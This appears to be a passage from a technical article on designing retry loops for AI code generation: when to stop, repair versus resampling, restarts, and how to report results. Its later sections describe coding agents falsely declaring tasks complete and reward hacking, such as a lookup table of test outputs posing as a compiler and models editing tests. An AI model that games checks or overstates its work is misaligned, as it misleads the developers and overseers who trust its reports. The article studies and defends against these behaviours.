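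In a stress test on school mathematics, this rule produced valid answers 60.6 percentage points more often than always making five repairs, and it used 0.72 repairs on average. Most of that difference comes from avoiding repairs that do damage. The rule can help much less with code that has a good test suite.

Some loops give each attempt a score, such as the program's running time, instead of a pass or fail. The value of another attempt is then its expected improvement over the best result so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) takes this idea from an economics problem called Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. The person should stop when the expected improvement from another box is less than the cost of opening it.

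*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within an attempt. A small predictor, trained on recorded runs, estimates how much the current attempt could still improve on the best score so far. If the estimate falls to a set threshold, the software abandons the attempt and starts another, up to a limit of 15. In replays of recorded shopping, science and household tasks, this method generally used fewer tokens than competing methods for the same quality. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on code, where progress may be harder to predict because a single edit can take a program from failing every test to passing them all.

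To use any of these rules, a developer needs an estimate of h. The simplest way to get one is to run a trial on similar tasks and make a table like the one from Arimbur's results. The trial needs a high cap on attempts, because runs that stop after three give no evidence about a fourth. The type of error can refine the estimate. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models eventually repaired about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari found that only about one in five programs that exceeded the time limit passed more tests on the next attempt.

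The cost also varies from task to task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the median run cost $0.11 on the cheapest of five software tasks and $1.16 on the most expensive. Failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones, by 13% to 83% in the comparisons reported in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025). They may cost more than their length suggests, because an agent's steps become more expensive as its history grows (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026). Late attempts mostly fail, so c should be based on the cost of failed attempts rather than the average cost of all attempts.

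Cutting each attempt short is a risky way to reduce c. *EET* (2026) describes a method that limits an agent's tool calls to the 25th percentile of past runs, with one extension to the median, which half of those runs exceeded. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them finished when the limit was 120. An attempt that stops halfway costs less, but the money is wasted if it leaves nothing to test.

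The orchestrator still needs a fixed cap on attempts, because its estimates of h and V may be wrong. Before reaching the cap, it can stop as soon as hV for the next attempt falls below c.

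## After a failed attempt: repair, start again or sample afresh

After a failed attempt, the orchestrator must choose what to give the generator next. Suppose the cap is six attempts and the first has failed. The orchestrator can send back the program with its error message and request a repair, up to five times. It can allow one or two repairs, then clear the history and have the generator start again from the task description. Or it can resample, which means having the generator write five more programs independently and keeping one that passes.

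Whatever its success rate, resampling has the practical advantage that the generator can write all five programs at once, because they don't depend on each other. Each repair has to wait for the previous test run.

### What makes a repair work

On HumanEval, Arimbur measured repair rates from about 77% for undefined names down to 45% for failed assertions. The rates seem to depend on how closely the error message points to the fault. The message for an undefined name contains the name, while a failed assertion gives only the line in the test where the wrong answer turned up, which is the same wherever the fault is. For example, a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list instead of the even ones runs without an error but returns the wrong total, so the model has to work back from the total to the faulty condition. On MBPP, where the programs are shorter, the repair rate for failed assertions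 was about 63%.

Loops tend to get stuck on failed assertions. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, gave four Qwen2.5 models up to six attempts per task. Failed assertions made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks), 93% on LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and all 40 on HumanEval.

They then tried these tasks again with more detailed feedback. Their software reran the failing test, recorded the values of the variables and wrote them into the program as comments. With this trace, the models resubmitted an unchanged program in 8% of BigCodeBench attempts instead of 28%. But the share of attempts that made more tests pass rose only from 13% to 17%, so many of the extra edits didn't make more tests pass. Tracing every failing test instead of only the first repaired fewer tasks (261 instead of 299) and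 used a third more tokens.

The wording of the repair request matters too. Arimbur compared three prompts, each with up to two repairs. The first gave only the error, the second asked for a short explanation of the bug before the fix, and the third asked the model to work out step by step what the error showed, what had caused it and how to fix it. The third prompt improved scores the most. With Llama 3.3 70B, it added 12.2 points to the first-draft score, compared with 11.0 for the short explanation and 6.7 for the error alone.

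Some of that difference is noise. The repair prompt can't affect the first draft, yet Llama's first-draft score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs. Counting only the problems that the first draft failed gives a fairer comparison. Llama repaired 20 of 26 with step-by-step diagnosis and 11 of 31 with the error alone. In Arimbur's main experiment, using the error alone fixed 13 of 28 within two repairs, still well behind the diagnosis prompt. The diagnosis prompt's advantage over the error alone was smaller for Qwen3 32B (3.6 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (1.8 points).

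Showing a model its failed program can also do harm. *Falsification, Not Exposure* reports on 290 cases in which very small models had failed a task in all eight earlier samples. The models then got four new attempts at each case with each kind of prompt. They solved 8 cases when the only feedback was the failed program, 26 when they also got the facts from running it, and 26 with no feedback. For these models, the facts seem only to have made up for the harm done by the failed program.

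Better explanations of a program's mistakes can raise the repair rate. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-4's explanations of its own mistakes with ones written by human programmers. The share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33% to 53%.

### Error cycling and anchoring

Repeated repairs sometimes lead back to an earlier kind of error without fixing the program. On the problem HumanEval/32, Arimbur saw Llama 4 Maverick make four unsuccessful repairs. The first program failed an assertion, the first repair used an undefined name, the next two failed assertions, and the last exceeded the time limit.

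Similar runs can succeed, though. On HumanEval/77, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to a failed assertion and back to a type error, then passed on attempt 4. On HumanEval/26, Llama 3.1 8B failed assertions three times before it passed. After three attempts, the error types in these two runs looked no more promising than those in the HumanEval/32 run.

A model can also get stuck by changing too little. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2–14% when it didn't. Verma calls this anchoring. In general, including the failed program hurt the models with the weakest first drafts most.

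### Clearing the history

Starting again with a cleared history removes the anchoring effect of earlier attempts. In the study that introduced the decay formula, Adnan and Kuhn tested such restarts on HumanEval with six attempts in all. They used the formula to calculate when each model's debugging would have lost 50% and 80% of its effectiveness, and cleared the history at one of those points. The numbers in brackets in the table show the debugging attempt at which the formula places the restart.

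| Model | No restart | Earlier restart | Later restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% (1) | 81.7% (2) |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% (2) | 57.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% (1) | 90.2% (2) |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% (1) | 70.1% (2) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% (1) | 85.4% (2) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% (2) | 94.5% (4) |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% (1) | 96.3% (3) |
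| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% (2) | 95.1% (3) |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% (3) | 91.5% (5) |

One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. Devstral and Codestral, the two models whose scores fell with the earlier restart, each lost one problem, and Phi-4 gained one. These three changes are consistent with no effect. Llama gained 16 problems, Mistral 14 and DeepSeek 13, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

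Codestral's gain of four problems at the later restart needs more caution. The formula places that restart at the fifth debugging attempt, the last the budget allows, so at most one fresh draft can account for the gain. Some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

The experiment supports restarting more than it supports the formula, because Adnan and Kuhn didn't test a simple rule such as restarting every model after attempt 3. That might have worked just as well. MapCoder already has a simple rule, allowing at most five of its 25 attempts on any one plan.

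### Repair against resampling

Studies of repair often use a single attempt as the baseline, which can be misleading because it credits repair with the benefit of the extra tries. In Verma's results with the 1.5B model, repair with full test feedback scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than the same number of retries with no feedback.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repair with independent sampling at equal budgets, and repair did better in only some cases. On APPS, a set of competition and interview problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems with ten drafts and one repair of each than with 20 independent programs, but 3% fewer with two drafts and ten repairs of each than with 22 independent programs. They concluded that varied first drafts matter more than repeated repairs, because variety makes it more likely that one draft is close to correct.

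Arimbur compared up to five attempts with repair against five independent samples on HumanEval, using newer models.

| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Resampling: solved | Resampling: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |

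Repair appears to do better with the 70B model, solving four more problems than resampling with half the tokens. However, Arimbur ran repair at a temperature of zero and resampling at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of randomness. It is hard to tell which method this favours, because a temperature of zero often gives a better first draft but can also leave a repair loop stuck on the same program.

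The token totals also seem to overstate what resampling needs. The repair loop stopped at the first pass, but the resampling total seems to cover five programs for every problem, even if the first one worked, which makes 820 programs at about 280 tokens each. If a resampler also stopped at the first pass, and 136 of the 164 problems passed on the first draft, as in Arimbur's main repair run, it would need at most 276 programs, or fewer than 80,000 tokens. Arimbur's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens probably wouldn't hold after this correction.

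Verma used the same temperature for all retries. Resampling beat repair with full test feedback by 6.1 points for the 1.5B model and 4.3 points for the 3B model. For the 7B model, the difference was one point and not statistically significant.

For larger models, Adnan and Kuhn's trace experiment compared resampling with repair on the 1,014 BigCodeBench tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve. Six fresh samples solved 227, and one fresh draft followed by up to five repairs with a trace solved 299. The first draft accounts for about 95 in both cases, so the remaining five attempts added about 200 solutions with traces and 130 without. The gap was widest for the largest model, at 72B, where repair with traces solved 58 tasks and resampling solved 34. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model without feedback tends to write the same wrong program again.

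On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples solved 29 of 449 tasks and repair using traces solved 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Attempts at competition problems often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm, and a trace of the wrong algorithm doesn't point to the right one. Some of the tests were also hidden, so the feedback was often only that one of them had failed. If only one of 1,000 plausible edits is right, a failure like that rules out just the edit that was tried.

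The form of the repair also matters. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) used test results to find the most suspicious lines of a failed program and had models of 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only those lines. On 177 failed programs, about 4% of these edits succeeded, compared with 10% of fresh programs. In nearly half of the edits, the model put back exactly the code Jha had removed. The models saw the surrounding code but no error message, so this is evidence against narrow edits, not against repair in general.

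Jha also found that 212 of 488 wrong programs passed every test a user would normally have. A loop with only those tests would report success on these programs and never try repair or resampling.

Resampling also does well on other measures of code quality. Kadam found that, at equal budgets of 4 to 16 model calls, sampling several programs and ranking them usually matched or beat self-refinement and a reviewer agent on complexity, security and judges' ratings.

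For short programs, the evidence favours resampling with small models, and repair with larger ones when a visible test gives a specific failure. Only Kadam's comparison includes a current frontier model. The others also provide little evidence about long tasks. Repair is probably more useful on those, because an agent may have spent an hour finding its way around a large project and would lose that work by starting again.

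### Choosing between programs as the loop runs

An orchestrator can also mix the options. REx, which Tang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, keeps every program it has written and at each step either repairs one of them or writes a new one. It is more likely to repair a program that passes most of its tests, but less so after several repairs of that program have failed.

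REx gives each program a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N)

h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed repairs of that program, and C sets how much weight the test results get. REx draws a random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number. This is Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option about as often as it is likely to be the best one.

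The mean of the distribution is (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N). With C at 10, a program that passes six of eight tests starts with a mean of 0.71, and one that passes four starts with 0.50. After five failed repairs, the first program's mean has dropped to 0.50, so the two are about equally likely to get the next repair. The means only rank the options, so 0.71 isn't a 71% chance that the next repair will work.

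REx treats a new draft as the repair of an empty program, whose distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N). After two failed drafts (N = 2), the mean is 0.25. Because the draws are random, REx sometimes chooses a new draft even when it has a promising program to repair.

With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best competing method on the hardest APPS problems, but no fewer on the introductory ones. It solved only slightly more problems in total, so its main benefit is that it needs fewer calls on hard problems.

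One weakness of REx is that it depends on h, and a program with one small error can pass the same number of tests as a program with several interacting errors. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, from the test output and each proposed edit, how many steps away a fix is. The repair model writes only the most promising edit out in full. With eleven repair models that were not used to train the small model, and a budget of 16 programs, this method solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. REx's simple formula provides most of the benefit, at least on these Python problems.

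SEIDR (Synthesize, Execute, Instruct, Debug and Rank) sets the balance between repairing programs and writing new ones in advance. *Fully Autonomous Programming Using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues) describes it as a search through a tree of programs. With a width of ten, SEIDR writes ten drafts and ten repairs of each, keeps the best ten of the resulting hundred programs, and repeats. With a width of one, it writes one draft and then only makes repairs, while a width as large as the whole budget means it only writes drafts.

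On 25 programming problems with a limit of 1,000 programs, a width of 10 did best and solved 19 in Python. Widths of 10 and 100 both did better than pure repair and pure replacement. These were single runs with Codex, an early code model. In repeated runs with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, widths of 16 or less usually did best, but no single width was best in every case.

SEIDR can also choose which programs to keep by lexicase selection, which favours programs that do best on particular tests over those with the best average. For example, it may keep a program that passes only the test for empty lists if every other program fails that test.

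### When a stagnation check should trigger a restart

A simple repair loop can get some of this benefit by restarting when it detects stagnation, instead of ending as stalled. Three signals are easy to compute, though each can trigger a restart too early: the generator resubmits an unchanged program, the same error comes back, or several attempts pass without a new best score.

An unchanged program is the most reliable of the three, and restarting then usually loses little because the repairs had stopped changing anything. But a restart would discard a correct program that failed only because of a flaky test or a broken sandbox, so the orchestrator should rule out infrastructure faults first. If the program itself is at fault, the orchestrator could also try adding a trace to the feedback before restarting, since traces sharply reduced unchanged resubmissions.

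A repeated error is weaker evidence. On HumanEval/26, a restart after two failed assertions would have cleared the history before attempt 4, when a repair worked, although a fresh draft might have passed too. Comparing the full error messages helps, because two failed assertions may come from different tests. A check for consecutive repeats misses some cycles. In Maverick's run on HumanEval/32, it would have fired only after attempt 4. A check for any error type seen earlier in the run would have fired after attempt 3, but it would also have interrupted Scout on HumanEval/77 just before it passed.

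Of the signs that a loop is stuck, the lack of a new best score covers the most cases but also gives the most false alarms. On the BigCodeBench tasks that defeated ordinary repair, Adnan and Kuhn found that only 13% of attempts made more tests pass. On tasks like these, a limit of one attempt without a new best score would therefore restart the loop almost every time. A limit of two allows for one dip in the score, but uses one more attempt when the loop really is stuck.

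In the earlier pseudocode, the line that returns STALLED becomes:

```
if stale >= stagnation_limit:
    if restarts >= restart_limit:   return STALLED
    restarts = restarts + 1
    stale = 0
    best = -1
    restart_now = true
```

After checking the cap and the budget, the orchestrator tests `restart_now`. If it is true, the orchestrator sets the feedback to none, clears the conversation and the old files, and resets `restart_now` to false. If the old files stayed in place, the generator could read the failed program and anchor on it again.

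The loop has to reset `best` when it restarts because a new draft often scores lower than the old program. Suppose the old program passed six tests and the new draft passes three. If the loop kept the old `best`, it would count the draft as a failure to improve and might restart again before repairing it. The orchestrator should save the old program separately, so that restarting too early wastes some attempts but doesn't lose the best program so far.

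## What the reporter says when the loop ends

A person may merge the code after reading the final report, or a program may deploy the code after receiving the report. Usually neither has seen the attempts, so both depend on what the report contains.

### What the report should contain

The reporter needs five things from the orchestrator's records:

- the terminal state;
- the returned program, if there is one, and the attempt it came from;
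- the tests that ran and the ones that failed;
- the number of attempts used, and the cap;
- what nobody checked.

Take the earlier four-attempt run, whose programs passed 0, 6, 6 and 5 of eight tests, and suppose it had no stagnation check and stopped at its cap. Its report could look like this:

```
Status:            EXHAUSTED (4 of 4 attempts used)
Accepted program:  none
Best program:      attempt 2 (failed, for inspection only)
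Tests, attempt 2:  8 run, 6 passed, 2 failed
Failed tests:      test_empty_list, test_duplicate_names
Last program:      attempt 4 (5 of 8 tests passed)
Test machinery:    no faults, no reruns
Not checked:       security, speed, inputs outside the 8 tests
```

The last line is the easiest to leave out, because a log has no entry for a test that nobody wrote. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, gives an example. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that text wraps around. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. A report that all public tests passed would have been true, but a count of tests per feature would have shown the reader how little evidence there was on floats.

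The report also has to describe the exact file the loop returns. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol built a program for repairing code and reported that the final version produced the required output on both development cases. But the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. An orchestrator can catch this by storing a hash (a short value computed from a file's contents) of each program it tests and comparing those hashes with that of the program it returns.

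### Which program to return when none passed

The orchestrator can return the last program, the best-scoring one or none.

The last program is the simplest choice because it is already in the workspace. In the example, that would be attempt 4, which passes one test fewer than attempts 2 and 3. Such regressions, where a repair breaks something that used to work, are common enough to matter. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked about 30 checks while models repaired infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. On average, 0.68 regressions had occurred by iteration 3 and 0.94 by iteration 5. Later repairs undid some of them, and 80% of those corrections came at the next iteration. A loop that reaches its cap just after a regression stops before it can make that correction.

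Training can make regressions less likely. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) gives its repair model no reward for a repair that fails any test the old program passed. But an orchestrator that has stored the earlier programs doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid regressions.

Returning the best-scoring program avoids this problem. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents search for higher-scoring programs and which selects the best one from the whole run. In one run of 50 tasks, the agent on task 44 started from a program that scored 0.826 and produced one that scored 0.782. If two programs tie, EvoTrias ranks the earlier one higher. Under that rule, the example run returns attempt 2, which is reasonable because attempt 3 made no improvement that the tests could measure.

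A high score can still be misleading when the task starts from existing code. For example, a bug fix might be checked with six old tests that the original code already passed and two new tests for the bug. A program that passes six of the eight may have fixed nothing, because the original code gets the same score. The report should therefore include the original code's score as well.

Returning nothing is the safest choice if other software will use the result automatically. But it discards work that a person could finish, and it also discards some programs that are already correct, as Reflexion's false rejects showed.

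The choice therefore depends on who receives the result. A developer can use the best failed program if the report marks it as failed, but a deployment script should get no program. One report can serve both if it keeps the accepted program and the best failed program in separate fields.

### What systems do at the cap

When *El Agente Forjador* marks a task as failed after its fifth iteration, the report the evaluator rejected is still in the workspace. It may look finished, and a user who opens it without seeing the status could easily trust it.

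*Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde et al., 2025) describes agents that check chip designs. Some agents write assertions about how the chip should behave, and critic agents review them. If the agents haven't settled on a correct assertion after five iterations, the system asks a human to supply it. In the published algorithm, the person can end the conversation, skip the request and let the agents continue, or write a reply. Only a reply resets the iteration counter, so a person who skips gets another request at the next message. The algorithm also has a mode that never asks a human. As printed, it doesn't check the counter in that mode, and only a termination message ends the conversation.

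Asking a human makes sense when the result is important and someone is available. If nobody is available, the run just waits. The report should also record which parts the person wrote, or the final result will make the agents look more capable than they were.

In Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues' *RestoreBench* (2026), agents try to rescue simulated power grids for which the standard calculation finds no solution. An Analyst proposes a change to the grid, an Executor tests it or picks another, and a language model called the Orchestrator commits the change or requests a revision. The Orchestrator can get only one revision, and if it requests a second, the software goes ahead with the Executor's latest change.

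The limit applies only to the argument between the models, not to the whole run, so this is less reckless than it sounds. A simulator rejects changes that break the rules and calculates the effect of the others. The run continues until the grid works, the agents have used ten changes or 40 minutes have passed. The simulator's software then records success, an exhausted budget or a timeout. A code-generation loop could similarly settle a dispute between a generator and a model reviewer by running the disputed program against the tests. Without tests, the same rule would return a program the reviewer had just rejected.

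Restate's *Evaluation Feedback Loop* is sample code from a company whose software lets workflows resume after a crash. One model writes a program and a second reviews it without running it, for up to three attempts. If the reviewer rejects the third, the function returns this:

```
{ code: "Max iterations reached", iterations: 3 }
```

A program that passes on attempt 3 also comes with `iterations: 3`, so the only sign of failure is the text in the field meant for the program. Software that saves this field to a file saves three English words that no Python or TypeScript interpreter can run. Running the file in a test runner gives a syntax error, and another loop might make several attempts at trying to repair the message as if it were code. The caller also doesn't receive the rejected programs or the reviewer's last objections, so it has nothing to continue from.

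Having the caller search for the error message isn't reliable either. One of Restate's suggested requests is a function that retries a failed operation. A correct answer to that request might well contain the words "Max iterations reached", and the caller would throw it away. The search would also stop working if a developer reworded the message.

The status and the program need separate fields because a status is one of a few fixed values, while a program can be any text. With separate fields, the caller checks the status first and uses the program only if the status is success. It can handle a blocked or exhausted run without guessing what the text means.

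### Reports assembled by code

A language model can write the whole report, or ordinary code can assemble it from the logs. EvoTrias uses code for the facts. An agent starts the tasks and, when the run ends, calls a controller that produces a deterministic run summary, so the same records always give the same result. Ai and colleagues designed it this way so that the bookkeeping wouldn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

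Individual tasks work similarly. When an agent stops, the software looks in the log for a successful attempt. It marks the task as completed if it finds one and as failed if it doesn't. The agent can't supply its own score, because the software reads the score from the evaluator's result file. The agent can give a short reason for a failure in its last message, but the software keeps that only for reporting.

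"Failed" covers agents that used up their attempts, gave up or stopped early, so a reader may have to rely on the agent's explanation to find out which happened. The orchestrator in a code-generation loop can avoid this problem by recording the specific terminal state.

Mansutti and colleagues also use code to write the report that one language model, the Executor, sends to another, the Orchestrator, during the run. The report lists the chosen change, whether the rules allow it and the result of a trial calculation. The Executor therefore can't report a failed test as a success.

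Code copies the log accurately, including its mistakes, so if the evaluator passed a wrong program, the summary will record a success. A model can often explain what two failing tests have in common or suggest what to try next, which is hard to do in code. It's probably best for code to fill in the status, the test counts and the attempts, and for a model to add a labelled explanation without being able to change those fields. Hatzesberger and Nonneman's migration system does something close to this by giving its report agent ready-made statistics.

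A report can give the correct status and still explain it wrongly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report on a successful task may misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain.

### How often agents wrongly claim success

Some of the clearest figures come from outside programming. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems, with a limit of 50 steps, on tasks that involved controlling several phones, computers and smart-home devices. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete when it wasn't, and in the other 41.7% it ran out of steps.

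The share of failed runs that end in a false declaration depends partly on how quickly an agent gives up or finishes. That share was 75% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen ran out of budget much more often and so made fewer declarations of any kind, which makes it look more honest by this measure. If every successful run ended with a declaration, about 85% of GPT-5.5's declarations were false and about 78% of Qwen's. The tasks were very hard for all five systems, which succeeded only 9.5% to 12.5% of the time. On easier tasks, a much larger share of the declarations would be true.

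*Multi-step SWE* labelled 2,157 final reports from coding sessions. When its work failed, Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion without naming any shortcoming 26% of the time, compared with 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. Running out of time explained few of the failures. Passing and failing sessions on the same step lasted about equally long, so a reporter can't use a session's length to spot a bad result.

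How far a user can trust a clean report also depends on how often the model fails. Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps and Grok 4.7 failed 86%. Across all the models, 73% of passed steps came with a clean report. If that rate held for both Opus and Grok, about one in five of Opus's clean reports would be wrong, and nearly nine in ten of Grok's.

These agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. Self-written tests can share the agent's misreading of the task, so running them before reporting doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 checkable steps. The study, which covered four agents, still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed too much. One of these was less clear-cut because Codex reported that its own tests were failing due to a missing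 package, though its message counted as a claim of completion and no hidden test passed.

Repeating the run may not expose a mistake either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. Its wrong answers were often confident and consistent across runs.

Sometimes the agent has already seen evidence against its claim. *AgentSWE* found that the records contradicted six reports on newly built agents. In one, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and said that all the agent's citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had given both development cases a low score and reported no matching citations.

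Model reviewers also overstate how much they checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to review a set of files left at least one completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The agents were reviewing files, not repairing them, so the figures apply most directly to evaluators that read code without running it. The orchestrator can log which files the reviewer opened and list the others as not checked.

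False claims were rare in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which gave 14 agent configurations small projects that each contained a tempting shortcut. Most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Small projects are probably easier to finish properly than the long tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, so agents have less to hide. Each configuration had only 12 such runs, and an agent that made false claims 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of making none.

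The same study compared each final message with the agent's log of commands, looking for cases such as a claim that the tests passed when the agent had run none. A reporter can make this check automatically before it passes on an agent's message. If the log contains no test run, the reporter should remove the claim or mark it as unsupported, even if the program later turns out to work.

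## Code that passes the evaluator without doing the task

A final report can match the log exactly and still mislead the user, because a program can pass every test without doing the task.

### Why a loop selects for passing

The loop keeps the first program that passes, whatever made it pass. Each failure also gives the generator information about the tests. Suppose a function has to calculate postage, and the first attempt fails with the message "expected 12.50 for 5 kg, got 11.00". The generator can pass this test by finding the pricing rule it missed. It can also pass by adjusting the rate until the 5 kg price is right, which gives wrong prices for untested weights, or by adding a line that returns 12.50 whenever the weight is 5.

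The adjusted rate is accidental overfitting, because the program is a real attempt at the task but fits only the cases in the tests. The added line is deliberate test-specific code, or special-casing, because its only function is to satisfy a test. An instruction not to special-case can prevent the added line but not accidental overfitting. Both are false accepts, which make up a larger share of the passes on hard tasks because correct programs are rare there.

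Checks other than tests have the same effect. Kadam ran loops in which the feedback came from a static analyzer, which looks for faults in code without running it. At equal cost, these loops did better than choosing among several samples only on the issues that the analyzer counts. A model judge rated the loops' code lower than the chosen samples for every model tested.

### Visible tests against held-out tests

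A system is reward hacking when it raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on 30 tasks that involve building a whole system, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

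Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length is only a rough predictor, though, since some short tasks also had large gaps.

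In the most blatant case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Returning the best-scoring program protects against regressions, but here it meant discarding a half-working compiler for a useless lookup table.

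Such exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, yet they count the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an honest programmer who ran out of time could leave the same gap, and even the genuine compiler had a 10-point gap. It is safer to treat the gap as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the code's correctness.

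Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's rose by 25 points and several others barely changed. Extra tests can show what is missing, but they don't help much if the generator can't build it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models should do better than those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

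### Tasks that no honest program can pass

A pass alone rarely shows whether the generator did the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, such as 3 for a function that should return 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. No correct program can pass either version, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

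GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on competition problems. Some models edited the tests. One GPT-5 program returned an object that compared as equal to any text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted its own calls so it could return a different answer the second time.

A real loop faces the same problem as these tasks whenever a test expects a wrong answer, because the loop can then succeed only by producing a program that breaks the specification.

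Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reused the competition problems from ImpossibleBench. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) introduced 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. In one task, a palindrome checker has to ignore punctuation, but a test requires it to reject a palindrome that contains punctuation.

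| Model | Ghosh, one-off tasks | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 86% |

None of Ghosh's models passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy.

Sonnet's two results show how much the cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model that satisfied the bad test may have been choosing between conflicting instructions. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs, so ambiguity probably explains much of the cheating in their main experiment. It doesn't excuse the agents'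 final reports, which clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of the cheating runs.

In Ghosh's logs, the number of consecutive failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance, and the agents wrote 16 of the 55 special cases before running any test. The agents could read the test file, so they didn't need error messages to learn the expected answers. Learning the answers gradually from failed tests matters more when the generator can't see the tests.

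### What happens after an accepted or rejected cheat

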